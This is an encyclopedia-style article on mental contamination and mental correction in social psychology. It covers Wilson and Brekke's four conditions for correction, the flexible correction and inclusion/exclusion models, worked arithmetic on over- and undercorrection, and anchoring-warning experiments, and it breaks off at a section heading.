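# Mental contamination and the failure to correct known unwanted influences

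## What mental contamination is and what it takes to correct it

In social psychology, mental contamination is an influence on a person's judgment, feelings or behaviour that the person did not want and either did not notice or could not stop. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the idea in a 1994 review article, *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*. The article also discusses correction, the attempt people often make to remove an influence from their judgment once they suspect it. Much of the research since then bears on whether knowing about an influence is enough to get rid of it. Clinical psychologists use "mental contamination" differently, for a feeling of dirtiness that arises without contact with any contaminant, which is the sense in *An Experimental Investigation of Moral Self-Violation and Mental Contamination* (2023).

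*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes an invented case in which Ms. Green, a partner in a prestigious law firm, is interviewing candidates for an associate position. She immediately dislikes one of them, Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney. He seems arrogant to her, and she thinks he lacks the brilliance she is looking for. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues against hiring him when the partners meet, but she wonders whether his race influenced her impression.

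Ms. Green can't settle the matter by thinking harder about Mr. Jones. According to Wilson and colleagues, people often know what their final impression is but not how it formed. Ms. Green knows that she thinks he is "arrogant" and "not brilliant enough", but those thoughts would feel the same to her whether they came from the interview or from a stereotype.

### The definition, part by part

Wilson and Brekke defined mental contamination as "unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that results in unwanted judgments, emotions, or behavior".

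An influence is "unwanted" if the person making the judgment would prefer not to have been influenced in that way. A partner who thinks it is fair to consider race, and rates Mr. Jones lower because of it, does him the same harm as Ms. Green does. That judgment is prejudiced, but it is not contaminated in Wilson and Brekke's sense, because the partner accepts the influence.

An influence can be unwanted even when it makes a judgment more accurate. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, distinguish rules that exclude evidence because it would mislead the court from rules that exclude it to serve another policy, such as protecting the privacy of what clients tell their lawyers. A judge who learns of a privileged admission and gives it weight may well reach a more accurate verdict, but the admission is still an influence that the judge wants,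 and has a duty, to keep out.

People can't object to an influence they haven't noticed, so "unwanted" has to mean that they would object if they knew about it. That is safe to assume when the influence is a random number, but less safe when it is a good mood or a friend's opinion, which some people would be happy to have acted on.

"Unconscious" can refer to several different gaps in what people know about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), an influential review of how well people can report on their own thinking, listed three. People may be unaware of what influenced them, unaware that they responded, or unaware that the influence affected their response. Ms. Green knows that Mr. Jones is black and that she dislikes him, but she doesn't know that his race affects how she feels about him.

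The words "or uncontrollable" extend the definition to people who are aware of an influence but can't stop it. Wilson and Brekke's term does not apply to someone who is aware of an influence and could stop it but chooses not to.

### Contamination and ignorance of a rule

Many bad judgments have a simpler cause, which is that the person doesn't know how to work out the answer. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people, the test will be positive for one who is ill and about fifty who are not, so a patient who tests positive has roughly a one in fifty-one chance, or 2%, of being ill. Someone who concludes that the patient is almost certainly ill has left out the base rate, meaning how common the disease is.

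Teaching helps with this sort of error. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a review of ways to reduce bias in medical diagnosis, cites studies in which people trained in rules of inference made fewer base-rate errors. Someone who has learned the rule can redo the calculation with the same figures and see where the first answer went wrong.

No formula turns a forty-minute interview into the correct degree of admiration for Mr. Jones, so Ms. Green has nothing to check her impression against. This is the main reason to treat contamination as a separate problem. The two problems can overlap, though. A doctor who knows the base-rate rule by heart may still apply it to a contaminated input, such as a guess about the disease's prevalence that a recent, vivid case has inflated.

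### Automatic processing and source confusion

Wilson and Brekke divided contamination into two kinds. One is the unwanted side effect of mental processes that run automatically and are usually useful. Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* includes their example, taken from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, of what happens when somebody hears a sentence such as "Jason is dishonest".

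On a view that goes back to Descartes, the listener first understands the sentence and then decides whether to believe it. On a view that goes back to Spinoza, the listener believes the sentence in the course of understanding it, and then has to make an effort to "unbelieve" it if it turns out to be false. The listener usually ends up with the same belief on either view, but not when he is too tired or busy to reach the second step. A Cartesian listener would then be undecided about whether Jason is dishonest, while a Spinozan listener would believe that he is. Gilbert's experiments favoured Spinoza's view, since people whose attention was taxed had trouble rejecting false statements. Gilbert also thought that believing first was an efficient habit, because most of what people see and hear is true.

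Automatic processing also causes harm because an early impression changes how a person interprets what comes next. Wistrich and colleagues stress that information can activate a schema, an organising idea that steers attention and interpretation. If Ms. Green forms the impression in the first minute that Mr. Jones is arrogant, a confident answer in the twentieth minute will sound like more arrogance, and by the end she will have what seem to her to be many independent pieces of evidence. Even if she then disregards the first minute, it will still have biased how she interpreted the other thirty-nine.

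The other kind of contamination is source confusion, in which people lose track of where a memory, belief or feeling came from. Suppose a colleague tells Ms. Green that Mr. Jones is hard to work with, then admits the next day to confusing him with someone else. Ms. Green intends to disregard the remark, but by the time the partners meet, she may have a vague sense that Mr. Jones is difficult and believe she got it from talking to him. She would then fail to disregard the remark because she no longer recognises it as the source of her impression.

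Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) tested the role of source confusion in eight experiments. They told participants to disregard certain information and concluded that source confusion determined how well participants did so.

### The four conditions for a successful correction

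Wilson and Brekke argued that to undo contamination, a person must be aware of the influence, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to change it. Suppose Ms. Green's firm scores candidates out of ten. Mr. Jones's interview deserved a 7, but his race lowered her rating by two points, so she leaves the interview thinking he deserves a 5.

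**Awareness.** If Ms. Green never suspects that race influenced her rating, she will keep the 5 and defend it in good faith. Knowing that racial bias exists isn't enough. Croskerry and colleagues note that physicians who know bias affects clinical judgment may still not believe that they are vulnerable themselves. She might also suspect bias where there is none. If race had played no part and she had rated the applicant a 7, a mistaken suspicion might lead her to raise it to a 9.

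**Motivation.** She may suspect the influence but still leave the 5 unchanged, perhaps because she has four more candidates to see. In a different example from Wistrich and colleagues, jurors hear damning evidence and use it even though the judge tells them to ignore it, because they think the defendant is guilty. Strictly speaking, these jurors are not contaminated, since they want the influence. An experimenter who sees only the verdict will have trouble telling them apart from jurors who tried to ignore the evidence and failed.

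**Direction and size.** Ms. Green is now aware of the bias and willing to correct it, but she has to decide how many points to add. If she adds one, Mr. Jones gets a 6, which is still a point too low. If she adds four, he gets a 9, which is two points too high and unfair to the other candidates. And if she thinks she was too *kind* to him, for fear of seeming prejudiced, she may take off two more points and end at 3, which is worse than doing nothing. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, write that people seem to have a sense of the direction of their bias but not always of its size. Ms. Green probably cannot know the size, because a researcher can estimate an influence by comparing many people who met it with many who did not, but she has only her one interview with Mr. Jones to go on.

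Motivation can make correction harder. Croskerry and colleagues describe a physician who diagnoses a patient's headache as harmless, only for the patient to die of a bleed around the brain. They expect this to change how the physician approaches headaches for years. It probably would, but the physician can learn very little from one death about how much more suspicious to be, and could easily end up ordering scans for everybody.

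**Control.** Finally, suppose Ms. Green knows the influence was worth exactly two points. She can easily write 7 on the form, but her dislike is harder to change. She may still speak up for Mr. Jones without much warmth, and her partners may notice. Croskerry and colleagues make the same point about clinicians, who can know they are at risk of bias in a particular case and still be unable to give up the conviction that bias produced.

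People find it no easier to control their thoughts than their feelings. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear. The students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. The usual explanation is that people have to keep a thought in mind to check that they are not thinking it.

### The possible outcomes of an attempt

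It helps to put this in symbols. Let *b* be the shift that the influence produced in a judgment, and let *c* be the amount that the person takes back, counted in the same direction as *b*. The error that remains is *b* − *c*. The possibilities are then:

- success, where *c* equals *b* and no error remains;
- undercorrection, where *c* falls short of *b* and part of the original error survives;
- overcorrection, where *c* exceeds *b* and the error changes sign;
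- no change, where *c* is zero;
- needless correction, where *b* was zero and the attempt itself creates the error.

Ms. Green's 3 also belongs on the list, as a correction in the wrong direction. The error grows because *c* has the opposite sign to *b*.

Nobody can observe *b* in a single person, so experimenters compare groups. They might let one group judge without the influence, expose a second group to it, and expose a third group to it along with a warning. The difference between the first two groups estimates the influence, and the difference between the last two estimates the correction. To detect needless correction, experimenters need a fourth group that gets the warning without the influence. Khan and colleagues use a related test for leanings that people bring to an experiment, counting a correction as successful if those leanings no longer predict the ratings.

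An average can make people's corrections look more accurate than they are. If half of a group of people in Ms. Green's position made no correction and the other half corrected by four points, the mean score would be 7, the correct score, even though none of them had given it.

### Anchors, primes and the early warning studies

Two kinds of influence come up again and again in this research, largely because experimenters can switch them on and off at will.

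An anchor is a number that a person encounters before making an estimate, and anchoring is the pull of the estimate towards that number. Experimenters usually ask first whether the true figure is higher or lower than the anchor, and then ask for the estimate. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) reports an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for a prison sentence. Judges given a demand of 34 months set sentences almost 8 months longer than those given a demand of 12 months for the same crime, even though the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. The explicit comparison may not be necessary. In five studies, *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found that an uninformative number could sway estimates without it, provided people paid enough attention to the number.

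Priming means making an idea easier to bring to mind by exposing someone to a related word or event. Reading about recklessness makes a person more likely to call a skydiver reckless, and reading about adventure makes them more likely to call the same skydiver adventurous. A shift in judgment towards the influencing information is called assimilation (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993), and a shift away from it is called a contrast effect. Contrast can be a sign that someone has overcorrected, but it also occurs without any correction, as when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water.

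By 1994, researchers had run many experiments in which they warned people about a bias, or drew their attention to its source, and then tested whether they could avoid it. Wilson and Brekke wrote that the results seemed to contradict one another (quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2010). In some studies awareness removed the contamination, while in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all.

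Priming research offers a clear example of people overcorrecting. People who have the idea of kindness in mind usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But when researchers made people aware that an arbitrary event had put the idea there, they often rated the stranger as less kind than they would have without the priming.

Caplan joked that economists would be more inclined to take such a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of human rationality, presumably because the errors might cancel out. They would if they scattered evenly around the right answer within each kind of judgment, but the priming results lean to one side. Undercorrected estimates of a prison sentence also don't help a stranger whom people rate too harshly.

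The scatter is roughly what we should expect if the four conditions are right. A warning can make people aware of an influence and perhaps willing to correct it, but most warnings include no information about its size, and none gives people control that they lack. However, this explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. Too small a correction can mean that people underrated the influence, too large a one that they overrated it, and no correction that they didn't care or couldn't control the influence. To predict a result, a researcher has to find out beforehand what people believe about the influence. Those beliefs are central to the flexible correction model that Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s.

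## Theories of how people correct a judgment they think is biased

### The flexible correction model

Wegener and Petty designed their model partly to explain why irrelevant influences so often bias even people who want to be accurate and have time to think. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, cite an experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put some of them in a good mood. The good mood made students with little reason to care about the product like it more, without changing their thoughts about it. Students with more reason to care thought harder, but the good mood still made them like the product more, by making their thoughts about it more favourable.

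Suppose Marta wants to buy a café and must forecast its weekly profit. She has just spent an afternoon with its charming owner. According to the model, she will correct her forecast for the influence of his charm only if she completes four steps.

Marta first has to look for a bias, which takes motivation and some spare attention. Going over the café's accounts again doesn't count as looking for one. Petty and colleagues suspect that people busy weighing the merits of a case will sometimes fail to notice that the person presenting it might be swaying them. Marta then has to find a possible source of bias. She may settle on the owner's charm, or on the sunny weather and never think about the owner.

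Next, Marta needs a belief about how the charm affected her forecast, including the direction and rough size of the effect. This belief is her naive theory of the bias, which she may have held for years or may make up on the spot. Petty and colleagues give the example of a speech on a crackly recording. Nobody has a rule for how far to believe a speech with static, but a listener can still decide that the noise put her off the speaker and rate him more generously to compensate. Finally, Marta has to be motivated and able to change her forecast in line with her theory.

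These steps look a lot like Wilson and Brekke's four conditions for a successful correction. The main difference is that those conditions require people to *know* the direction and size of the influence, whereas Marta only needs to have beliefs about them. The flexible correction model therefore covers failed corrections as well as successful ones.

It also follows that the actual bias does not directly determine how Marta corrects her forecast. A second buyer, Ines, might make the same forecast after meeting the same owner. Marta lowers her forecast because she thinks charming people make her too optimistic, while Ines raises hers because she thinks she distrusts charming people and is too hard on them. They correct in opposite directions even though the owner may have had exactly the same effect on both of them.

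A mistaken theory can therefore lead to any of the failed corrections described earlier, including correction for an influence that had no effect. In the second experiment by Petty and colleagues, for example, some students corrected for a speaker's likability even though it had not affected their judgments, and so created a bias.

Like Wilson and Brekke's conditions, the model can explain almost any result after the fact. In one experiment by Petty and colleagues, for example, students corrected for a speaker they disliked but not reliably for one they liked. They suggest that the students may have expected the likable speaker to have less influence, or may have been less motivated to correct for him. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Wegener and Petty have also run stricter tests, measuring people's theories separately and checking whether those theories predicted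 the corrections.

The model can apply even when people can't describe what they are doing. Petty and colleagues think that a new correction generally takes effort and some awareness of the possible bias, but may become more automatic with practice. They also allow that people may not know which of their own theories about bias they used.

### Earlier theories, in which people take something out

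Leonard Martin, working from research on priming, proposed in *Categorization and Differentiation* (1983) that an impression of a person shifts towards a prime while the reaction to the prime persists, and away from it once that reaction has ended. This idea developed into the set/reset model.

Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997), in *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*, explain the later version step by step. People first assimilate their reaction to a person or product towards whatever is on their minds. They may then ask whether that reaction is appropriate. If they decide that something irrelevant has influenced it, they try to separate out that influence and suppress it. They often suppress too much, which produces a contrast effect.

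Martin and colleagues proposed that people overcorrect because they find it difficult to tell their reaction to a person apart from a reaction caused by something earlier. Suppose a task has put the idea of kindness into someone's mind, and she then reads about a man who carries his neighbour's shopping. Some of the kindness she sees in him comes from the task, and some comes from what he did. If she tries to discount the kindness that came from the task, she may also discount some that came from his actions, and so rate him as less kind than she would have if she had never done the task.

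Separating the two reactions takes effort, so people who don't make the effort should keep the original bias. Meyers-Levy and Tybout describe an earlier study in which people saw an advertisement for a new restaurant that mentioned in passing what used to be in the building. When it had been another restaurant, people liked the new one more if they had a good opinion of the old one, however hard they thought about it, presumably because they considered one restaurant a fair guide to another. When it had been a clothing store, people who put in little effort still assimilated, but those who thought harder showed contrast and liked the restaurant more when they had a lower opinion of the store. They presumably saw that a clothing store had nothing to do with the food and then overcorrected.

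Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless developed a broader account, the inclusion/exclusion model. They assume that evaluating anything takes two mental representations, one of the thing itself (the target) and one of a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. Information that they include in the target pulls the judgment towards itself, while information that they exclude from the target can push the judgment away.

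Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, tested this using Richard von Weizsäcker, then the very popular president of West Germany. He had belonged to the Christian Democratic Party for decades, but his office required him to stay out of party politics. They asked some people which party he had belonged to for more than twenty years, which invited them to think of him as a Christian Democrat. They asked others which office set him apart from party politics, which invited them to leave him out. Everyone then rated a party's politicians on a scale from 1 to 11. On average, the Christian Democrats got 6.5 from people asked about his party, 5.2 from people asked nothing about him, and 3.4 from people asked about his office.

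The groups had only around twenty people each, but the differences are large. The same popular man raised or lowered his party's rating depending on whether people counted him as part of it.

Schwarz and Bless distinguish two ways in which exclusion can produce contrast. One is subtraction. If a voter has three politicians in mind and rates them 10, 4 and 4, the average is 6, but leaving out the first lowers it to 4. The other is comparison, in which the excluded politician becomes part of the standard and makes everyone else look worse. Comparison should also lower ratings of other parties, because voters would hold them to the same standard. But in the experiment, people rated the rival Social Democrats between 6.2 and 6.3 whichever question they had answered, which suggests subtraction.

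Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, list three reasons why people might exclude information when judging a target. They may think an irrelevant influence brought it to mind, they may think it doesn't represent the target, or they may avoid using it because they have already told the listener about it. Only the first reason concerns correcting contamination. Someone who has been thinking about Richard Nixon, for instance, may, without trying to correct a bias, find another politician more trustworthy by comparison simply because that politician isn't Nixon.

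To exclude a thought from a judgment, people have to see its influence as unwanted as well as notice where it came from. In priming experiments, researchers present the priming task and the judgment as two unrelated studies, so participants assume that the first shouldn't affect the second. Bless and Schwarz point out that in ordinary conversation, by contrast, people are supposed to build on what others have just said. Survey respondents who remember an earlier question therefore don't reliably show a contrast effect.

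### Where the theories disagree

When the influence is an ordinary prime, all of these theories can predict that it will pull a judgment towards itself, and that people will notice and push the judgment back, perhaps too far. *The Flexible Correction Model* (Chien, Wegener and colleagues, 2014) calls the earlier accounts "subtraction" theories and notes that they were designed for biases of this kind.

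The theories make different predictions when people think that something has pushed their judgment *away* from it. Bless and Schwarz use the example of someone who rates the weather in Hawaii and then in the American Midwest. She gives the Midwest a 3, but suspects that it seems so bad only because she has just been thinking about Hawaii.

If correcting means removing her favorable reaction to Hawaii from her rating of the Midwest, the 3 should fall and the two places should seem less alike. The flexible correction model predicts that she will instead raise the 3, say to a 5, because she thinks Hawaii made her too harsh. This brings it closer to her rating of Hawaii.

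Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, found that people who expected a contrast effect corrected their judgments towards the context. This is strong evidence that correction does not always move a judgment away from the context.

The evidence damages the assumption that every bias starts as assimilation more than it damages the inclusion/exclusion model. Bless and Schwarz accept that people sometimes correct their answers by using a naive theory, and treat this as a separate process. They could also have argued that the person drops Hawaii from her standard of comparison, which would raise the Midwest's rating without her needing to know whether Hawaii had raised or lowered it. That would add to their account of awareness, though, in which people exclude a thought from the target if it came to mind for the wrong reason, and may then add it to the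 standard.

The theories should also differ on whether telling people how much a prime actually influenced them would prevent overcorrection. In the flexible correction model, people overcorrect because they exaggerate the prime's influence, so this information ought to help if they believe it. In Martin's model, they overcorrect because they can't tell which of their reactions came from the prime, and knowing the size of its influence wouldn't help them tell.

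The competing theories can explain many of the same everyday biases. Chien, Hsiao and colleagues (2019), in *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements*, concede that the alternatives to a theory-based account can explain many of the biases that moods cause. In their view, a theory-based account has the advantage of covering more cases, since people can correct for anything they believe has biased them, even if it is hard to describe as information they included or left out.

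### Recomputation and adjustment

The psychologist Fritz Strack distinguished two ways people might correct a judgment they think is biased. In recomputation, a person sets aside the tainted information and forms the judgment again from the rest. In adjustment, she keeps her original judgment but shifts her answer in the direction opposite to the presumed bias.

Strack and colleagues explain that recomputation is possible only if people have other information that the influence hasn't affected. Adjustment doesn't require such information, but it does require some idea of the direction and strength of the bias.

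Marta could recompute by setting her forecast aside and making a new one from the café's bank statements. She wouldn't need to know how much the owner's charm had affected her, as long as it didn't affect how she read the statements. But if she likes the owner, she may treat a bad month as bad luck and a good one as typical, which would leave her with a second contaminated forecast that she trusts more than the first. She would do better to ask someone who has never met him to read the statements. She could instead adjust her original forecast by taking off a few hundred pounds, which would be quicker, but she would have to guess how much to take off.

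An observer usually can't tell which method a person has used, because both might produce the same number. Strack and colleagues propose looking at related judgments that the person hasn't tried to correct. If Marta has recomputed, her picture of the café has changed, so her views on how many staff it needs and whether it could survive a bad winter should change too. If she has only adjusted, her picture of the café hasn't changed, and she may write down a sensible figure for its profit while still being far too hopeful about the winter. When they published the idea, the only evidence they could cite was an unpublished student thesis.

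The theories differ largely in whether correction changes a person's mental representation or only the answer. Martin's model and the inclusion/exclusion model describe changes in how a person represents the target or the standard. Bless and Schwarz place corrections based on naive theories at the output stage, where people alter the answer but not the representation behind it. They expect such corrections mainly when people have no untainted information to use, or when forming a new representation would take too much effort. They also suggest that people are more likely to adjust the answer if they notice the influence after making a judgment, and to change the representation if they notice it before. In 2010 they wrote that this still needed systematic testing.

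### The arithmetic of adjustment

Let *T* be the answer a person would have given without the influence, *b* the bias the influence added, and *g* the bias she believes it added. Her uncorrected answer is *T* + *b*. If she subtracts all of *g*, her corrected answer is *T* + *b* − *g*, and the remaining error is *b* − *g*.

Suppose Marta would have forecast a profit of £200 a week if she had never met the owner, but his charm raised her forecast by £300, to £500. Any correction she makes depends on how much she thinks he swayed her.

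| Believed bias (*g*) | Corrected forecast | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £450 | £250 too high |
| £400 | £100 | £100 too low |
| £700 | −£200 | £400 too low |
| −£100 | £600 | £400 too high |

If she thinks the charm was worth £50, she undercorrects, but the forecast improves a little. At £400 she overcorrects, but the forecast improves much more. At £700 she predicts that a profitable café will lose money, and her original forecast was more accurate. In the last row she thinks, as Ines did, that she was too hard on the owner. She raises the forecast by £100 and is as far from the truth as she was with £700, but too high instead of too low.

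The correction reduces the size of the error only when (*b* − *g*)² < *b*², which simplifies to *g*² < 2*bg*. So *g* must have the same sign as *b* and be less than twice its size. For Marta, *g* must be above zero and below £600.

If the bias is large, she can overestimate it by half and still halve her error. If it is small, a correction can more easily make her forecast worse. If the owner had swayed her by only £30, taking off £100 would leave her forecast £70 too low, more than twice the original error. If he hadn't swayed her at all, any correction would introduce an error. Knowing the direction of a bias is therefore not enough to justify a correction of any particular size.

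She could be cautious and subtract only half of the bias she suspects. The correction would then help as long as she suspected less than four times the true bias, but if her suspicion were exactly right, she would leave half of the bias in place.

Researchers can usually tell a forecaster only the average size of a bias, and correcting by that amount can leave individual forecasts wrong. Suppose she forecasts the profits of four cafés whose charming owners lead her to overestimate by £100, £200, £400 and £500. The average bias is £300, so she subtracts £300 from each forecast. The remaining errors are −£200, −£100, £100 and £200, which average zero, so she no longer leans towards optimism. But her forecasts are still off by £150 on average, and the forecast for the first café is worse than before, because the £300 correction is more than twice the £100 bias.

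The average squared error equals the square of the average bias plus the variance, which measures how much the bias differs from case to case. Here that is 90,000 (300²) plus 25,000, or 115,000. Subtracting the average bias removes the 90,000 and leaves the 25,000. To do better, Marta would need some sign of how much each owner had affected her. If half the owners had added £300 and half had taken £300 away, the average bias would be zero, and knowing it would not help her.

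### Estimating a bias from a record of past decisions

People can also try to learn their bias from experience. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, begin with a manager who finds in her company's records that past estimates were, on average, 10% higher than the actual outcomes. It seems natural for her to take 10% off her current estimate. Governments and professional associations recommend such adjustments, known as reference class forecasting, and the UK Department for Transport has used them for the costs of large projects.

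They argue that the gap in the records may exist even if the estimates were not biased. Their first example is an entrepreneur who decides which projects to take on. Each project costs *c*, which is less than 0.5, and its revenue is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She doesn't know the revenue in advance, but she has an estimate of it. With probability *p* the estimate is exactly right, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the project. Across all projects, the average estimate and the average revenue are both 0.5, so the estimates are not biased.

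The entrepreneur doesn't know any of this. She has only a record of the past projects she took on, since she never finds out what the others would have earned. She works out how much the estimates for those projects exceeded their revenues on average, treats that as the bias, and subtracts it from each new estimate. She takes on a project if the result is at least as large as its cost.

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5. At first she trusts the estimates and takes on every project estimated at 0.4 or more. Their estimates average 0.7. Half of the estimates are right, so those projects earn 0.7 on average. The other half are random, and those projects earn 0.5 on average. Average revenue is therefore 0.6, so the estimates look 0.1 too high.

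She starts subtracting 0.1 from each estimate, so she now accepts only projects with estimates of at least 0.5. Their average estimate is 0.75 and their average revenue is 0.625. The gap has grown to 0.125, so she subtracts more and raises her cutoff again.

The process settles down when the bias she believes in matches the gap in the record it produces. If she believes in a bias of *g*, she accepts projects with estimates of at least *c* + *g*. The average gap among those projects is (1 − *p*)(*c* + *g*)/2. Setting this equal to *g* and solving gives

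*g* = *c*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

With these numbers *g* is about 0.133, and she turns down every project with an estimate below about 0.533.

A person who accepts only the projects she estimates highly can end up correcting for a bias she doesn't have, because she sees only some of her mistakes. High estimates are more likely than low ones to be too high by chance, so the projects she accepts tend to disappoint her. Projects with low estimates tend to do better than expected, so her errors balance out overall, but she turns those projects down and never sees how they would have done.

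Her rule is also too simple because it assumes that every estimate is off by the same amount, but the error depends on how high the estimate is. Estimates for the projects she accepts are 0.133 too high on average. At her cut-off of 0.533, where the size of the correction affects her decision, they are only about 0.017 too high on average. Estimates below 0.5 are too low on average.

The mistake costs the entrepreneur money. A project with an estimate of 0.45 will earn 0.475 on average, more than its cost of 0.4, but she predicts about 0.317 and turns it down. Someone who understood how the estimates worked would accept any project with an estimate of at least 0.3. The entrepreneur rejects a third of the projects worth taking on.

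More experience won't help her, since Antler and Bachi assume that her record is already infinitely large. It won't give her a reason to change her correction either, because the projects she accepts keep falling short of their estimates by exactly the amount she expects. If her record included the rejected projects, she would see that the average bias was zero and accept everything from 0.4 upwards, which is better but still too cautious. According to Antler and Bachi, she could make the best decisions even with the incomplete record if she worked out the expected revenue for each estimate separately instead of subtracting a constant.

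This is a mathematical model, so it can't show how often people make this mistake. But Antler and Bachi prove that, under fairly general conditions, a person who reasons this way will always overestimate how inflated the estimates are. They suggest this may help explain why firms often demand returns on an investment that are much higher than the cost of the money they invest.

An employer's record of past hires has the same gap, because it doesn't show how the rejected candidates would have done. If Ms. Green looked back at the associates she had rated highly, she would probably find that many had turned out a little worse than she expected, partly because some had been lucky in their interviews. She might conclude that she rated candidates about a point too high and start taking a point off everyone, which would lower Mr. Jones from a 5 to a 4 when he deserved a 7.

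## Experiments that warn people about anchoring

Ms. Green had to guess the direction and size of her bias. People in an anchoring experiment can get more help, because the experimenter chose the anchor and knows which way it shifts estimates. The experimenter can tell them this, ask them to resist the anchor, and compare their estimates with those of people who never saw it.

Wilson and colleagues warned people about anchoring in Study 5, the last study in their 1996 article on the subject. In Study 4 they offered a prize for accuracy but gave no warning. In both studies they asked students at the University of Virginia how many physicians and surgeons the local phone book listed. Students in the anchor groups first got a sticky note with an identification number. The experimenters said they had picked the number at random, but it was always between 1928 and 1935. The students copied it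 down, said how it compared with the number of physicians, and then gave their own estimate.

Both of these later studies left out students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the question, so the results concern people who were largely guessing. In the article's first study, students drew the number 1,930 from a bag and then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations (159 at the time). The anchor swayed only those who knew little about the subject.

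### A prize for accuracy

Study 4 tested whether people could avoid anchoring if they had a good reason to be accurate. Wilson and colleagues promised 58 students that whoever answered one question most accurately would win dinner for two at a local restaurant. That question was the one about physicians for some students and a later one about how many varieties of rice people grow worldwide for the others. Half of the students got the anchor.

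The anchor raised estimates considerably (*r* = 0.45, where 0.5 counts as a large effect), and the prize did not appear to weaken this effect. Students competing for the prize on the physician question gave higher estimates with or without an anchor. Wilson and colleagues speculate that the extra effort led the students to decide that their initial estimates were too low.

The two anchor groups had only 22 people in total, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the prize. But *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes decades of other research in which people with more reason to be accurate likewise showed as much anchoring as everyone else.

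They also offer an explanation. If you had to guess how many hairs a buffalo has after considering the number 500,000, you might have no idea but suppose it was a bit more, and say 520,000. If someone then offered you money for accuracy, you might go higher. But you might also worry that you had already gone too far, or should have gone down, and move back towards 500,000. If some people move away from the anchor and others move back, the average may hardly change.

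Simmons and colleagues asked some people for the highest temperature ever recorded in a human being and others for the average temperature of a bobcat. People tend to start from the same number for both, presumably normal human body temperature. They know that the human record must be higher, and those more motivated to be accurate moved further from their starting point. On the bobcat question, where people don't know whether the answer is higher or lower, the more motivated people stayed closer to it.

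In Wilson and Brekke's terms, a prize therefore gives people motivation to correct an estimate but no information about the direction or size of the bias. A warning can at least indicate the direction.

### The nine conditions of Study 5

In Study 5, Wilson and colleagues divided 408 students into nine groups. One group saw no anchor, and another saw the anchor without a warning. The other seven saw the anchor and got a warning that varied in content and timing.

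| Group | What the experimenters told people | When |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Nothing | |
| Anchor only | Nothing about its influence | |
| No direction | A number in someone's head can influence later answers | Before the anchor |
| False direction | Large numbers *lower* later answers | Before the anchor |
| Correct direction | Large numbers raise later answers | Before the anchor |
| Correct and specific | The same, and that the identification number might have this effect | Before the anchor |
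| After copying | The correct and specific warning | After copying the number |
| After comparing | The correct and specific warning | After comparing it with the number of physicians |
| After estimating | The correct and specific warning, with a chance to change the answer | After the first estimate |

The warnings included a made-up example of the effect on a different question. The experimenters also asked people to be careful not to let this "contamination effect" happen to them and to give the most accurate estimates they could.

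The different timings tested whether an early warning would make the anchor easier to resist. Someone warned beforehand might keep the number out of her thinking, while someone warned after answering can only change the answer. The false warning tested whether people use what they hear about the direction of a bias. If they do, those who believe that the anchor lowered their estimates should raise them.

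The warnings did not eliminate anchoring. Students who saw no anchor guessed 219 physicians on average, and all eight anchor groups guessed significantly more. Wilson and colleagues found no significant differences between any two anchor groups, whatever the warning and whenever it came. All eight groups were compared with the same no-anchor group of about forty-five students, so an unusually low average in that group would have made every anchor group look biased. That seems unlikely, because the no-anchor group in an earlier study had averaged 221.

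### How far people corrected

The students who were warned last gave one estimate before the warning, averaging 745, and another after it. Their second estimates were significantly lower, but still higher than those of the no-anchor group. This is the best evidence in the study that people tried to correct for the anchor, because it compares the same people before and after the warning.

Nobody had warned these students when they made their first estimate, so 745 also roughly shows how the anchor affects people without a warning. In the notation used earlier, the bias *b* is 745 − 219, or 526 physicians. The other groups' estimates show how much of this bias might have disappeared.

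| Warning | Mean estimate | Excess over 219 | Share of the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 487 | 268 | 49% |
| Correct and specific | 539 | 320 | 39% |
| Correct and specific, after copying | 501 | 282 | 46% |
| False direction | 641 | 422 | 20% |

On these figures, people given a correct warning removed a little under half of the bias. The percentages are approximate because each row compares different people. A few very high guesses can also raise an average a lot, so Wilson and colleagues ran their statistical tests on the logarithms of the estimates. The averages also do not mean that each student corrected by about half.

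The students who got the false warning gave significantly higher estimates than the three correctly warned groups in the table combined. This suggests that people used what they had heard about the direction. But the evidence is modest, because it comes from a comparison of four selected groups, with a *p*-value of about 0.03, after tests of individual pairs had found no significant differences.

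People falsely warned that the anchor had lowered their estimates should have averaged above 745 if they believed it, but they averaged 641. This could be chance, given how much such guesses vary. Alternatively, any warning may make people somewhat warier of the anchor, and being told the wrong direction may have cancelled only part of that benefit.

### Why the corrections fell short

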